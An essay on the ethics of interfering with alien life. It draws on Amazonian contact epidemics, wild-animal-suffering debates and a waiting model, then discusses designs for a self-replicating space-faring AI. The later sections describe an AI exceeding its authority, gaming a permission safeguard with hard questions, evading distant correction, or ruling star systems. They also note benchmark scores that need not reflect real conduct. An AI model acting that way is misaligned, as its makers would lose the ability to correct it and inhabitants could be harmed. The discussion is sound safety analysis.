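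Outsiders would rarely have to choose between relieving the animals and allowing persons to evolve. The crew could remove the pain of early death and let the rest of evolution continue. They would have to choose only if intelligence could not evolve without that pain, which seems unlikely when the pain is felt by larvae that die within days of hatching. The value of future persons is therefore a reason not to end or colonize a promising biosphere, or to redesign it in ways that make intelligence less likely, but it is almost no reason to withhold mild help.

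The reason not to colonize would be much stronger if the planet had animals that already made tools and taught their young to use them, because persons might then be likely to evolve within a few million years. But outsiders who took those animals' land would also wrong the animals themselves, whatever their descendants might have become.

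## Acting or waiting when the effects are unknown

No real crew could be certain what the treatment for the larvae's pain would do. They could test it on animals in tanks, but they could only guess how a whole planet would respond. Captain Picard would tell them not to try, because he thinks interference always ends in disaster. Nobody has ever interfered with life on another planet, so any evidence for his view must come from Earth, where people have often made contact with isolated societies and changed many ecosystems.

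### What contact did to isolated peoples

More than 50 Indigenous societies in the Amazon region still live mostly apart from the outside world. Nearly all of them probably know that outsiders exist, so anthropologists use "contact" to mean the start of regular, peaceful dealings with them. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. Three quarters of the epidemics were measles, influenza or malaria. The median epidemic hit a population of 180 and killed 18% of it within a year. The mean death rate was 25%, and the worst epidemic killed 97%.

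Small populations are especially vulnerable because diseases such as measles soon run out of people to infect and disappear. When measles returns, perhaps decades later, hardly anyone is immune. People of all ages fall ill together, and nobody is well enough to fetch food or look after the children. Some researchers also suspect a genetic weakness, but death rates have fallen so quickly that immunity and medical care must explain much of the vulnerability.

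The epidemics also came back, on average about every seven years. Three at the median death rate would kill 45% of a population, ignoring births. Some peoples lost far more. According to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, the Nambikwara lost 90% in eight years. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied 238 surviving populations in Brazil and found that all had suffered heavy mortality around the time of contact, though most were growing again within a decade. Peoples who died out are missing from a sample of survivors, which makes contact look safer than it was. A list of epidemics makes contact look more dangerous than it was, because it leaves out any contact that made nobody ill.

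Contact has become less deadly over time. Walker and colleagues estimate a death rate of 24% for contact in 1963 and predict 10% for contact in 2015. Every epidemic in their list since 2000 killed fewer than 5%, but there were only four, and two were hepatitis, probably of a type that rarely kills. Walker's co-author Kim Hill, who arrived within weeks of several first contacts, concluded that deaths can fall almost to zero if a team treats people around the clock, feeds them and stays for years. One band of the Ache in Paraguay lost one person out of 25 after contact in 1978, and another lost none out of 35 after missionaries arrived in 1979 and stayed. The missionaries who looked after the Yora in Peru went on leave after about six months, and dozens of people died within weeks.

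These groups were tiny, and Hill took part in some of the events he describes. But if his account is even roughly right, disaster is not inevitable. The Yora deaths also suggest that rescuers should not start giving help they are unwilling to continue, since people who have come to depend on a doctor are in great danger when she leaves.

### The dispute over controlled contact

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, Walker and Hill (2015) urged governments to plan contact with isolated peoples instead of leaving them alone. According to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they wanted doctors and interpreters to stay for at least a year, with enough food and a way to monitor people's health. They argued that loggers, miners and drug smugglers would reach these peoples anyway, so it would be better for doctors to get there first.

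Survival International (2015), which campaigns for the rights of tribal peoples, called the editorial "dangerous and misleading" and said that the contacts it cited as examples had killed many people. Its *A Dangerous Controversy* insists that contact is "always fatal" and that only the peoples themselves may choose it. "Always" is too strong if none of the 35 Ache died. Survival International's *Defending tribes' right to remain uncontacted* (2015) makes a better argument. It points out that forced contact was Brazil's official policy for decades and devastated countless tribes, which suggests that a plan that works for a devoted team of doctors may fail when a government runs it.

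Conrad Feather of the Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights group, thought that oil companies and loggers would take over any programme of contact. In *Isolated tribes* (Feather, 2015), he noted that Peru had already opened about a third of the Yora's protected area to gas extraction, despite its policy of leaving such peoples alone. In a letter printed beside his, the anthropologist John Bodley argued that the policy is right but governments fail to enforce it. He added that contact may only mean that isolated peoples join the world's poor.

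In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (2016), Walker, Kesler and Hill used satellite images to measure the forest clearings of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was large and growing. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizable growth. Walker, Kesler and Hill recommend contact only when a group is not growing and a well-organised team is available. If there is no such team, they recommend protecting the land better and preparing one.

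They describe the seven small groups as critically endangered, but a group that clears the same area every year may be stable, and satellites can't show whether it wants visitors. They also report that people interviewed after contact agreed that they had stayed hidden mainly because they feared slavery or extermination. This is important evidence, but only survivors could be interviewed, and people who died of measles might have judged contact differently.

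Even people we can observe directly can be hard to understand. On Centauri Dreams, the former American diplomat Michael Michaud describes the Mashco Piro of Peru. Some stood on a river bank and let boats see them, while others shot arrows at Peruvians, and a raid on a village for supplies killed two people. They may have disagreed among themselves, or wanted tools but not neighbours.

In October 2025, Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries and warned that half could disappear within ten years if governments and companies did not act. So ten years after the editorial, both sides believed that isolated peoples were in great danger, but they disagreed about whether it was easier for governments to keep intruders out or to provide competent doctors.

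### How far the comparison with aliens goes

Most people who made contact with isolated societies on Earth wanted something from them, such as land, labour or converts. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two explanations for the collapse of Indigenous populations, one centred on a lack of resistance to European diseases and another in which disease was only one cause, along with wars, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. If the second is largely correct, much of this history is evidence about the effects of conquest, and weaker evidence about the effects of visitors who want nothing. Walker, Kesler and Hill point to research showing that Indigenous populations in twentieth-century Brazil had earlier been, on average, over five times larger than they were when sustained peaceful contact began. Much of the loss therefore came before then,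 during hostile encounters.

Aliens and their visitors might also be unable to catch each other's diseases. The measles virus copies itself using the machinery of human cells, and alien cells would probably lack what it needs. A mould that can digest almost anything might still grow in alien flesh, particularly if the aliens had evolved no resistance to it. If meteors once carried life between two planets, their inhabitants could be related closely enough to infect one another. A doctor in the Amazon can't sterilise herself, but visitors to another planet could reduce all these risks by sending sterilised machines instead.

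An alien society would also face no equivalent of the loggers unless other travellers were on their way to it. Without such travellers, Walker and Hill's main reason for early contact would not apply, and there would be much less reason to think that leaving the society alone is dangerous.

Even if nobody falls ill, aliens could lose their religion or their confidence in their own abilities after contact with outsiders. Death rates don't measure this damage, but outsiders who want to trade with aliens should worry about it.

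### Are ecosystems too complex to help?

Helping the larvae would not destroy a religion, but it might affect their world in ways nobody expects. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) accept that suffering in nature gives people a reason to relieve it, and that people should intervene if they can do so without risking ecological disaster. But they argue that, for now and for the foreseeable future, nobody has reason to expect a large intervention to reduce suffering rather than increase it. They set aside small rescues, such as pulling a fawn out of an icy lake, because these hardly affect the total amount of suffering.

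Their argument relies on a change in how ecologists think. Older theories described ecosystems as returning to a single balance after a disturbance. On the newer view, an ecosystem can settle into any of several states, and a large enough disturbance can push it from one into another. For instance, a clear lake may turn green and murky after years of fertiliser runoff, and stay murky long after the runoff stops. An ecosystem's response also depends on its history, so two lakes that look alike may respond differently to the same treatment. An ecosystem's resilience is the amount of disturbance it can absorb without changing state. Resilience is greater when several species do the same job, because the others can take over if one dies out.

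Delon and Purves apply this to the proposals for smaller litters and plant-eating predators. Having thousands of young helps a species recover from a bad year. If outsiders reduce that number without making each animal hardier, a drought or a new disease might wipe out the species. Predators that eat plants might compete with their former prey for food. If a gene drive caused trouble, a second drive could overwrite the edited gene, but it might not undo the ecological damage. Several such changes could also interact, so more ambitious plans carry more risk.

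The argument shows that these plans are risky, but not that they would probably do harm. Someone who has no idea whether an intervention will help or hurt should expect, on average, no change in suffering. A less resilient ecosystem also doesn't necessarily contain more suffering. If a lake loses half its fish, fewer fish are left to starve. Delon and Purves themselves say that the amount of suffering in degraded ecosystems would vary greatly. They therefore need another reason to rule out intervention. They suggest the value of species and wildness, and the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

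Brian Tomasik thinks the complexity of ecosystems is a poor excuse for inaction. On his website Reducing Suffering, he asks readers to imagine a world in which scientists study disease in great detail but regard any attempt to cure it as naive. The chemistry of the human body is as complex as any food web, yet doctors have learned to treat high blood pressure. Weather forecasters and economists also work with systems they only partly understand. Tomasik adds that past ecological blunders are weak evidence against intervening, because hardly anyone responsible for them was trying to help wild animals.

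Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, makes a similar point about stoats, which settlers brought to New Zealand to control rabbits. The stoats ate native birds instead. That was a disaster for the birds, but nobody knows whether it increased the total suffering of New Zealand's animals.

The history of medicine supports Tomasik only partly. Doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, believing it helped. They learned otherwise by comparing patients who were bled with patients who weren't, which was possible because there were many patients and a mistake with one didn't harm the rest. A planet has only one biosphere, but it may have thousands of lakes, and a crew could treat a few isolated ones and compare them with the others.

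Katz favours trials of this kind. He would start where the ecological risk is small compared with the likely benefit, such as in cities or places isolated by water or fences. He would also vaccinate animals against the cruellest diseases and eliminate parasites whose loss would hardly affect other species. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) also favours interventions with large benefits and small ecological risks, and argues that research alone is not enough while so many animals are suffering. Delon and Purves want better models of how interventions affect ecosystems and animals' welfare. Despite the opposing titles, neither side would redesign a whole biosphere with present knowledge. Trials in isolated lakes would help build the models Delon and Purves want.

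### Rabies and screwworm

Two long campaigns have reduced suffering in wild animals, though governments ran them to protect people and livestock. In 1978 Switzerland began leaving out baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes, and other European countries followed. Most of western and central Europe is now free of fox rabies. The disease persists farther east, so countries near the affected areas still put out baits. Katz considers the ecological effects fairly mild. Foxes that don't die of rabies eventually die of something else, and fox numbers rose in several countries. Rabies is such a bad way to die that vaccination probably helped the foxes, but nobody set out to measure this.

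The other campaign was against the New World screwworm, the flesh-eating fly that Esvelt proposes to wipe out. Female screwworms usually mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male usually has no young. From the 1950s, American scientists bred huge numbers of flies, sterilised them with radiation and released them from aircraft. By 2006 this had cleared the fly from the United States, Mexico and Central America as far as Panama, where regular releases maintained a barrier against its return. The barrier failed in 2023. By September 2025 the fly had spread back to northern Mexico, about 110 kilometres from Texas, and the United States was planning a new factory for sterile flies.

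For decades, the screwworm campaign spared wild deer as well as cattle from a horrible death, which is evidence against the claim that interference always ends badly. Its recent failure shows that relief may last only as long as somebody maintains it. That failure largely brought back the old problem rather than creating a worse one, but a mistake on the larvae world might be much harder to undo.

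### What waiting is worth

A simple model with invented figures illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the crew consider a change to the larvae world that would last until a million years from now. Success would halve the suffering on the planet, and failure would raise it by half. The chance of success is 0.6 if they act now and 0.9 if they first spend 10,000 years studying.

The unit of value is one year of the planet's present suffering. Each year after the change, success averts half a unit and failure adds half a unit. If *p* is the chance of success and *w* is the number of years the crew wait, the expected value is

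(*p* − 0.5) × (1,000,000 − *w*).

Acting now has a 10% chance of averting 1,000,000 years of present suffering, so it averts an expected 100,000 years. Waiting 10,000 years raises the chance to 40% and leaves 990,000 years to avert, so it averts an expected 396,000. The crew could wait as long as 750,000 years for the better odds before the two options became equal. Because a 10,000-year delay uses up only 1% of the available time, it would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success only from 60% to just over 60.6%.

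Other assumptions give very different results:

| Change to the model | Acting now | Waiting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 396,000 |
| Study doesn't improve the odds | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| The horizon is only 12,000 years | 1,200 | 800 |
| Harm the crew cause counts double | −100,000 | 346,500 |
| A failure now can be undone after 100 years, and study makes later success certain | 497,980 | 495,000 |
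| The chance that the crew ever act after waiting is 20% | 100,000 | 79,200 |

Katz argues that the difference between doing and allowing harm shouldn't rule out an intervention that is more likely to help than to hurt. Whether this is right depends on how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it. If harm the crew cause counts twice as much as harm they allow, acting is better than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above two thirds, so a 60% chance is too low.

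Reversibility changes the result most. In the original model, the crew cannot undo a failure. If they can undo one after a century, they lose 50 units by failing and can still use what they learn later. Acting now is then slightly better than waiting, even if 10,000 years of study would make success certain. Wild Animal Initiative (2019), a research group, adds that completely reversing a bad outcome may not be worth the effort, since the same time and money might do more good elsewhere.

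Katz would subtract what he calls an irreversibility premium from a plan's expected benefit. The premium is the risk of permanent ecological change multiplied by the value of the future options that change would close off. He compares species and soils to Lego pieces, because losing some limits what anyone can build later. The premium would be large for a gene drive that could spread across the planet and small for a trial in one lake whose animals also live elsewhere. The crew could therefore start treating a few isolated lakes immediately and leave the rest of the planet alone until they know more.

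All these calculations count a year of suffering averted in the distant future the same as one averted today, but the larvae that hatch during the study won't benefit from help that comes after it. That is another reason to help some of them early, if the crew can do so without endangering the rest.

### Deadlines

The same reasoning favors acting rather than waiting in the asteroid case, because the farmers will otherwise be dead in 50 years. If outsiders have a 60% chance of deflecting the asteroid today, acting saves six million of the ten million farmers in expectation, while waiting 10,000 years saves none. Pearce's reply that emergencies leave no time to wait is right in this case.

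A short delay could still be sensible. If ten years of measuring the asteroid's orbit raised the chance of success to 90%, the expected number saved would rise to nine million. The change in speed needed to deflect the asteroid would grow only from about four millimetres per second to about five. Outsiders should keep measuring as long as each extra year improves their chances more than the lost time reduces them.

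Outsiders can sometimes postpone the deadline for acting. If a weak push would delay the impact by a century, they could use that time to develop a better plan. The argument over contacting isolated peoples is also partly about whether a deadline can be changed. Walker and Hill treat the arrival of loggers and miners as a deadline for contact, while their critics want governments to remove that deadline by guarding the land.

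The slavery case has no single deadline, but each slave can be helped only while alive. If slaves live for 50 years, 200 generations of them would die during 10,000 years of study.

### When more study doesn't help

Waiting makes sense only if the crew learn something useful. If ecosystems are as unpredictable as Delon and Purves fear, the chance of success might stay at 60% however long anyone studies them. Waiting 10,000 years then loses 1,000 units and gains nothing. If the chance stays below 50%, the crew should not act. They could find out whether they are learning by predicting what will happen in a lake each year and checking whether their predictions get better.

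Watching can also change what the crew are trying to understand. In the satellite study, the only group that was clearly growing was also the only one known to come out and shoot arrows at passing aircraft. Elsewhere, people hid in fear. Low-flying planes therefore frighten the people they are used to count, and repeated flights might drive them away from their gardens. Satellites avoid this problem, but they show much less. On the larvae world, a probe that carried foreign microbes into the sea could change the biosphere the crew had come to study and help. The crew should learn what they can from orbit before landing, and keep some lakes free of instruments for comparison.

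The other danger is that waiting never ends. After the first 10,000 years, a second 10,000 would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success from 90% to 90.5%, and the crew could keep finding such small improvements for a very long time. They might also lose interest, or have to ask permission from a home world whose replies take centuries to arrive. In the original model, acting now is better if a crew that waits has less than about a 25% chance of ever acting. Before the study starts, the crew could agree on what result in the test lakes would be good enough, and on a date by which they must either act or explain to someone outside the project why they haven't.

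## What an expanding AI should be built to do when it finds life

The first spacecraft to reach an inhabited planet may have no crew, because machines can survive a journey of thousands of years much more easily than people can. Pearce's rescue missions, for example, depend on robots that copy themselves at each star. A mission without a crew would need an expanding AI, meaning an AI system that spreads through space and acts there without continuous human direction. The crew above the larvae world can argue, change their minds and write home for advice, but the builders of an expanding AI would have to decide before launch what it should do when it finds life.

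### Power, distance and fixed values

An AI that can mine asteroids and build copies of itself would be far stronger than the society in the asteroid case, and there might be nobody nearby to restrain it. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's fear of AI systems that take everything for their own purposes. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips.) Carlsmith says that in the future Yudkowsky fears, only hard power and ethics can protect a boundary, and the AI would have all the hard power. The farmers would have no army and no court to appeal to, so their safety would depend entirely on the AI's values.

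The builders would have to choose those values before anyone had met the life they would apply to. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith describes the challenge of making an AI's motivations carry over safely to situations unlike its training, the first time safety depends on it. Finding alien life would be such a situation, since the training might include many stories about aliens but no real encounters with them. Carlsmith thinks the challenge is harder when the motivations are less human-like, because people are then less able to predict how they will apply.

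Copying would also multiply any mistake in the original probe's values, whereas human settlers would make different mistakes from one another. If each probe builds two more with the same values, the thirtieth generation has about a billion probes, all with the original error.

The makers could not correct the AI quickly, because no signal travels faster than light. If the AI is 1,000 light-years away, an answer to a question takes 2,000 years to arrive. In the asteroid case, where the impact is 50 years away, it could get an answer in time only from makers within 25 light-years. Fewer than 200 star systems are that close to the Sun, out of many billions in the Milky Way. The answer would also come from people who did not build the AI. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs 10,000 years to cover 1,000 light-years, so its first question would arrive 11,000 years after launch,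 which is almost as long as humans have farmed.

### Five designs

Builders could give the AI a fixed non-interference rule, tell it to maximize welfare, or make it stop and ask them whenever it found life. They could also have it do what they would want on reflection, or give it a staged rule that allows emergency rescues but requires consent or delegated authority for anything more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a version of the reflective design for a real AI, and one of its safeguards resembles stopping to ask. The other designs mostly adapt ideas developed for human conduct, so the verdicts below are inferences that supporters of those ideas might dispute. The verdicts also assume that the AI is 1,000 light-years from home.

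| Design | Microbe case | Larvae case | Asteroid case | Slavery case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed non-interference | Leaves the ocean alone | Leaves the animals alone | Lets ten million people die | Stays out |
| Maximizing welfare | Replaces the microbes with beings that can be happy | Ends the pain, perhaps by replacing the animals | Saves the farmers, then may redesign them | Frees the slaves, then may redesign everyone |
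| Asking its makers | Loses little by waiting | Waits through 2,000 generations | Gets an answer 1,950 years too late | Waits through 40 generations of slaves |
| Its makers' wishes on reflection | Probably leaves the ocean alone, since people disagree | Unclear | Saves the farmers | Opposes slavery, by means that are hard to predict |
| Staged rule | Halts, observes and reports | Treats the pain only with delegated authority | Deflects the asteroid in secret | Helps within its authority if the slaves ask, otherwise waits |

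### A fixed rule and its loophole

A fixed non-interference rule suits builders who suspect that their ethics may be wrong, because a false theory of welfare does no damage if the AI never acts on it. The closest model for such a rule is Starfleet's Prime Directive.

A rule against intervention leaves a loophole if it covers only acts meant to change what happens to a planet's life. An AI could obey it while mining every asteroid in the farmers' system, taking apart their moon and surrounding their star with solar collectors, because its only aim would be to gather material and energy. Yet blocking 1% of the starlight would cool an Earth-like planet by about 0.7°C, and spreading ice would cool it further. Blocking 10% would cool it by more than 7°C, which is more than Earth cooled in the last ice age.

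Builders could close the loophole by forbidding harmful effects as well as harmful intentions, and by putting the whole star system off limits. This need not limit expansion much. If one system in 1,000 has life, the AI gives up 0.1% of the systems it could otherwise use. Carlsmith admits that an ethics of boundaries has to say when something becomes someone's, and he asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory. The farmers have never seen the asteroids in their system, so they don't own them in any ordinary sense. But their descendants may need them, and a guardian wrongs a child by spending her inheritance even if she doesn't know about it.

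Even with the loophole closed, the rule would let the farmers die. It would also be harsher in an AI than in a starship captain, because a well-built AI would never break it. Picard relented when Sarjenka called for help, and Starfleet's captains break the directive so often that viewers seldom see what strict obedience would do.

### Maximizing welfare

Pearce's rescue missions come close to the second design, although he aims to abolish suffering rather than maximize welfare in general. An AI that maximized welfare would save the farmers and also give weight to the larvae's pain.

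An AI built to maximize total welfare, as utilitarianism recommends, would have no reason to stop at rescuing aliens. Carlsmith compares utilitarianism with the paperclip maximizer. In theory, and with enough power, both would kill everyone, because the atoms in human bodies could better serve their goals in another form. A utilitarian would turn them into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Such an AI might therefore save alien farmers from an asteroid and later replace them with hedonium.

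Even if that conclusion is right, the builders might have the wrong theory of welfare. If they measured an animal's pain by how much it writhed, the AI could meet its target by paralysing the larvae. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that learns to make people smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He doubts that a longer list of principles would help, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and a powerful AI would disregard whatever the builders left out. He mentions "With Folded Hands", the Williamson story that gave science fiction the phrase "Prime Directive". In that story, the robots' protection leaves people no liberty.

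A welfare maximizer that was unsure of its theory would be more careful and would prefer changes it could reverse. It might also keep promises and respect boundaries because such policies usually turn out well. Carlsmith notes that consequentialists often defend ordinary moral rules this way. On Earth, though, people who break such rules lose allies and provoke retaliation. An unrivalled AI would have little reason to fear either, so its restraint would depend on what it calculated at each new planet.

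Carlsmith would rather give other agents' values some weight in themselves. He calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what others do within a space that is properly theirs. He thinks a man who woke up among peaceful aliens that devoted all their resources to paperclips should mostly leave them alone, even if he found paperclips dull. But privacy doesn't excuse torture, and Carlsmith accepts that preventing suffering or genocide can justify crossing a boundary, often because doing so stops a worse violation on the other side.

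This distinction handles the slavery case well. The slaveholders are already violating other people's boundaries, so an AI with Carlsmith's values would have a reason to intervene, though not to change the society's religion or redesign its people. The distinction would also rule out replacing the farmers with hedonium. The larvae case is harder, because nobody there is violating anyone's boundaries and the animals can't tell outsiders what their own boundaries are. Carlsmith counts suffering among the things that can justify crossing a boundary, so his view could permit the crew's treatment.

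He also doubts that respect should depend entirely on consciousness. Aliens might examine human brains, not find a feature that their theory of consciousness requires, and conclude that humans aren't conscious. An AI could make the same mistake about aliens, so it should be slow to decide that beings who build houses and argue with one another don't deserve respect.

### Stopping to ask

Yudkowsky proposes giving a young AI a safeguard like the third design. If the AI finds human wishes too unpredictable or contradictory to work out, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

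An AI on Earth may be able to ask its programmer for advice and get a quick answer, but an AI 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for a reply. Asking still makes sense when nothing is urgent. In the earlier model of a million-year project on the larvae world, the wait would use up only 0.2% of the available time, so it would be worthwhile even if the advice improved the odds only slightly. In the asteroid case, however, advice on how to prevent the impact would arrive nearly 2,000 years after it happened.

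The advice would also be out of date. Suppose the AI reports that a society keeps slaves, and messages take 1,000 years each way. By the time the makers' reply arrives, the slaves may have freed themselves, or the society may have collapsed. The makers would need to send instructions for each situation the AI might find by then, which would be much like writing its values in the first place.

They would depend on the AI for their facts as well. If it mistook a ten-year term of service for slavery, its report would repeat the mistake. They could ask for raw observations, but checking them would require more questions, and each exchange would take another 2,000 years.

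It is also unclear why the makers should have the final say. They know much more about what they want than about what the farmers want. Asking the makers can stop an AI from acting on a mistaken theory, but their permission is no substitute for the farmers' consent. The makers may have died out or stopped listening. An AI that waits for permission would then do nothing forever, so it needs instructions for what to do if it gets no reply. If those instructions let it do as it liked, an AI eager to act would have a reason to ask questions that were hard to answer.

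### What the makers would want on reflection

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is attractive because an AI that could predict its makers' answers wouldn't have to wait for them. Yudkowsky illustrates volition with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

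CEV applies this to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would keep people's options open where it could not predict their future wishes.

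Yudkowsky considered these ideas tentative. Before finishing the essay, he decided the rules about agreement might belong in a later arrangement rather than the initial one, and he warned that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. According to a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he proposes CEV only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

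If the predictions were accurate, CEV would do well in the asteroid case. Almost everyone would presumably want the farmers to live, so the AI could act at once. People would probably keep disagreeing about the microbes, as Sagan and McKay did, and the bias towards prevention would then protect the ocean from irreversible changes. The larvae case is less clear. Some people would want the pain to stop and others would want the biosphere left alone, though both groups might accept a treatment that preserved every species.

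CEV gives a direct say only to humans. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Carlsmith objects that the reasons for including all of humanity, such as fairness and not being a jerk, also seem to apply to some AI systems with values of their own. The same argument applies to the farmers, whose planet is at stake. Bostrom goes further in one respect, proposing in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that AI should conform to the norms of a possible cosmic community of advanced civilizations.

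*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) makes a similar objection on behalf of animals and possible digital minds, and proposes a "Sentientist" version of CEV. If CEV consults only humans, animals' protection depends entirely on what humans come to think of them. This is so even if wiser humans would recognize that animals matter and the AI would act accordingly. Similarly, slaves could fairly complain about a system that consulted only their masters, however wise those masters became.

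Directly including every sentient being raises its own problems. If the larvae world has a billion breeding pairs, ten trillion young hatch in each generation, and with one vote each they would outnumber humanity by more than 1,000 to one. It is also hard to say what a larva would want if it knew more. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating an infant's mind on its own might never lead to an adult, because the plan for it to grow up comes from its genes and its parents. An AI extrapolating a larva's wishes might have to invent nearly all of them.

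A mistake in CEV could be permanent. Suppose Americans had launched a probe guided by CEV in 1800, when their country still allowed slavery. Yudkowsky hopes that the extrapolation would have moved beyond their prejudices, so that the probe opposed slavery wherever it found it. If the extrapolation had stopped too early, the probe would have taken those prejudices to other stars, and no abolitionist could have reached it in time to correct it.

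Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously and complains that other plans have no emergency exit. Under his plan, the AI would replace the arrangement or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes rejected it. But this safeguard depends on the same predictions, so an AI that wrongly concluded that its makers would approve would carry on. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before anyone switched the system on. Such a judge couldn't review decisions about life that nobody had yet found, but could at least find out what the AI would do in cases like the four here.

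Even if its predictions are good, the AI should be careful about relying on aliens' hypothetical consent. Yudkowsky says a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. By this standard, the AI can't assume that the farmers would want new bodies if they were wiser.

### A staged rule

The fifth design lets the AI do a little immediately and more only with someone else's agreement:

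1. When it finds signs of life, it stops expanding in that star system and its neighbourhood.
2. It observes from a distance, without contaminating anything.
3. It reports what it has found to its makers.
4. It averts extinction from outside causes if it can do so without contact.
5. It goes further only with the consent of the inhabitants or authority that its makers have delegated to it.

Parts of this rule have precedents. Randolph and McKay would begin by studying alien microbes without contact, and Article 98 requires rescue without putting the rescuer in command. Yudkowsky thinks an AI should need less agreement to hold back than to act.

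The first two stages are harder than they sound because life in an ocean under thick ice may be invisible from outside the system. An AI that mined before looking could destroy that life without knowing. It would have to survey a system before using it, and treat any moon that might have an ocean as inhabited until it had checked. This could delay the AI, but it would gain much less from hurrying than an unexamined biosphere could lose.

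In the fourth stage, the AI would save the farmers without waiting for an answer. The case for deflecting an asteroid heading for the larvae world is less clear, because people with suffering-focused views might think that rescuing the biosphere would only prolong the pain. But nobody could bring the biosphere back after an impact, whereas the makers could still authorise the treatment later if the AI saved it. That is a good reason to make deflection the default, although the animals would keep suffering if the treatment never came.

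An outside threat might also be another expanding AI, perhaps one that strips every system it reaches. If the fourth stage covered such threats, following the rescue rule could start a war. Builders could allow the AI to warn the newcomer, negotiate with it and share evidence that the planet is inhabited. If these failed, the AI would have to abandon the farmers or fight, and any AI strong enough to defend a star system could also rule it.

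Even the power to move asteroids is dangerous. A probe that can push an asteroid away from a planet can also push one towards it, as Sagan pointed out about human plans for asteroid defence. Builders could make the probe announce every push to the nearest other probes and require several of them to agree on the orbit. This would catch a faulty instrument, but not an error in the values that all the probes shared.

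The fifth stage requires the most from the builders. The larvae can't consent, so the builders would have to authorise any treatment. Before launch, they could authorise trials in a few isolated lakes, provided the AI had first correctly predicted the results of smaller tests. Anything that might spread across the planet would need a new decision from home. In the slavery case, if the society already knew about the AI, the builders could let it refuse trade that supported slavery and give refuge to people who escaped. They would have good reason not to authorise a war in advance, since nobody could know which society the AI would be fighting.

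If the slaves had never heard of outsiders, the AI would report what it saw and wait. With ten million slaves in each generation, 400 million people would live in slavery during those 2,000 years, which is the worst thing about the staged rule. A human crew couldn't justify waiting forever, and neither could the AI if it were as trustworthy as a good crew. But an AI free to overthrow any society it judged unjust would endanger every society it misunderstood. How much freedom it should have depends on how well its builders can test its judgement and whether they can correct it later.

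Builders could make it safer to correct the AI from home by letting any recognised authority tell it to stop, but requiring several independent authorities to agree before it changes a biosphere. Otherwise, a dictator who seized the transmitter 5,000 years after launch could turn every probe into a weapon. Someone could also misuse the power to stop the probes, but that would usually do less harm, unless a probe was needed to deflect an asteroid.

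It is also unclear who could delegate authority over a whole planet. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities in space. A state could authorise a probe, but it couldn't continuously supervise one that took 2,000 years to answer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse include space governance among the challenges that rapid AI progress could make urgent. They worry that whoever expands first could control enormous resources. An agreement to prevent that would be a natural place to require every expanding AI to stop when it finds life.

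### What AI companies ask of their models

No company has built an expanding AI, but some have published principles for their current models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a long list of things Claude should weigh, including the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect existing boundaries and forms of life, which is close to Carlsmith's view, and to give high priority to not undermining human oversight, which is closer to the third design. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, starts from its mission to benefit humanity. Neither company was writing instructions for dealing with alien life, and listing an interest doesn't determine how much an AI will give up to protect it.

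### How present models answer and act

Inspect Evals' *MORU* ("Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty") is a set of test questions, some of which deal directly with alien life. It has 67 questions, each in English, Malay and Hindi (201 in total). In about half, the model plays a researcher who has found organisms in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. In one of these, the chief geologist wants to drill faster to collect 50% more water, which would probably kill any organisms near the drill. In another, two scientists disagree about whether the organisms' chemical signals could amount to pain. The remaining questions concern digital minds, vulnerable people and the values of AI systems.

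Other AI models grade the answers on up to 16 points, such as whether an answer suggests a less harmful alternative. Each applicable point scores one or zero. In a February 2026 run, five models answered every question three times. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, 0.842, and Grok 4.1 Fast the lowest, 0.711. All five scored above 0.93 for suggesting ways to reduce harm. They did much worse, between 0.361 and 0.587, on taking precautions with unfamiliar beings that might be sentient, which is the first thing an AI would need to do if it found life.

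Inspect Evals gives no separate score for the Europa questions, so a model could have a good average despite poor answers about aliens. One of the two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also one of the models tested. The graders check whether answers raise considerations such as uncertainty and harm, so a model can score well by writing a thoughtful answer, regardless of how it would act if it controlled the drill.

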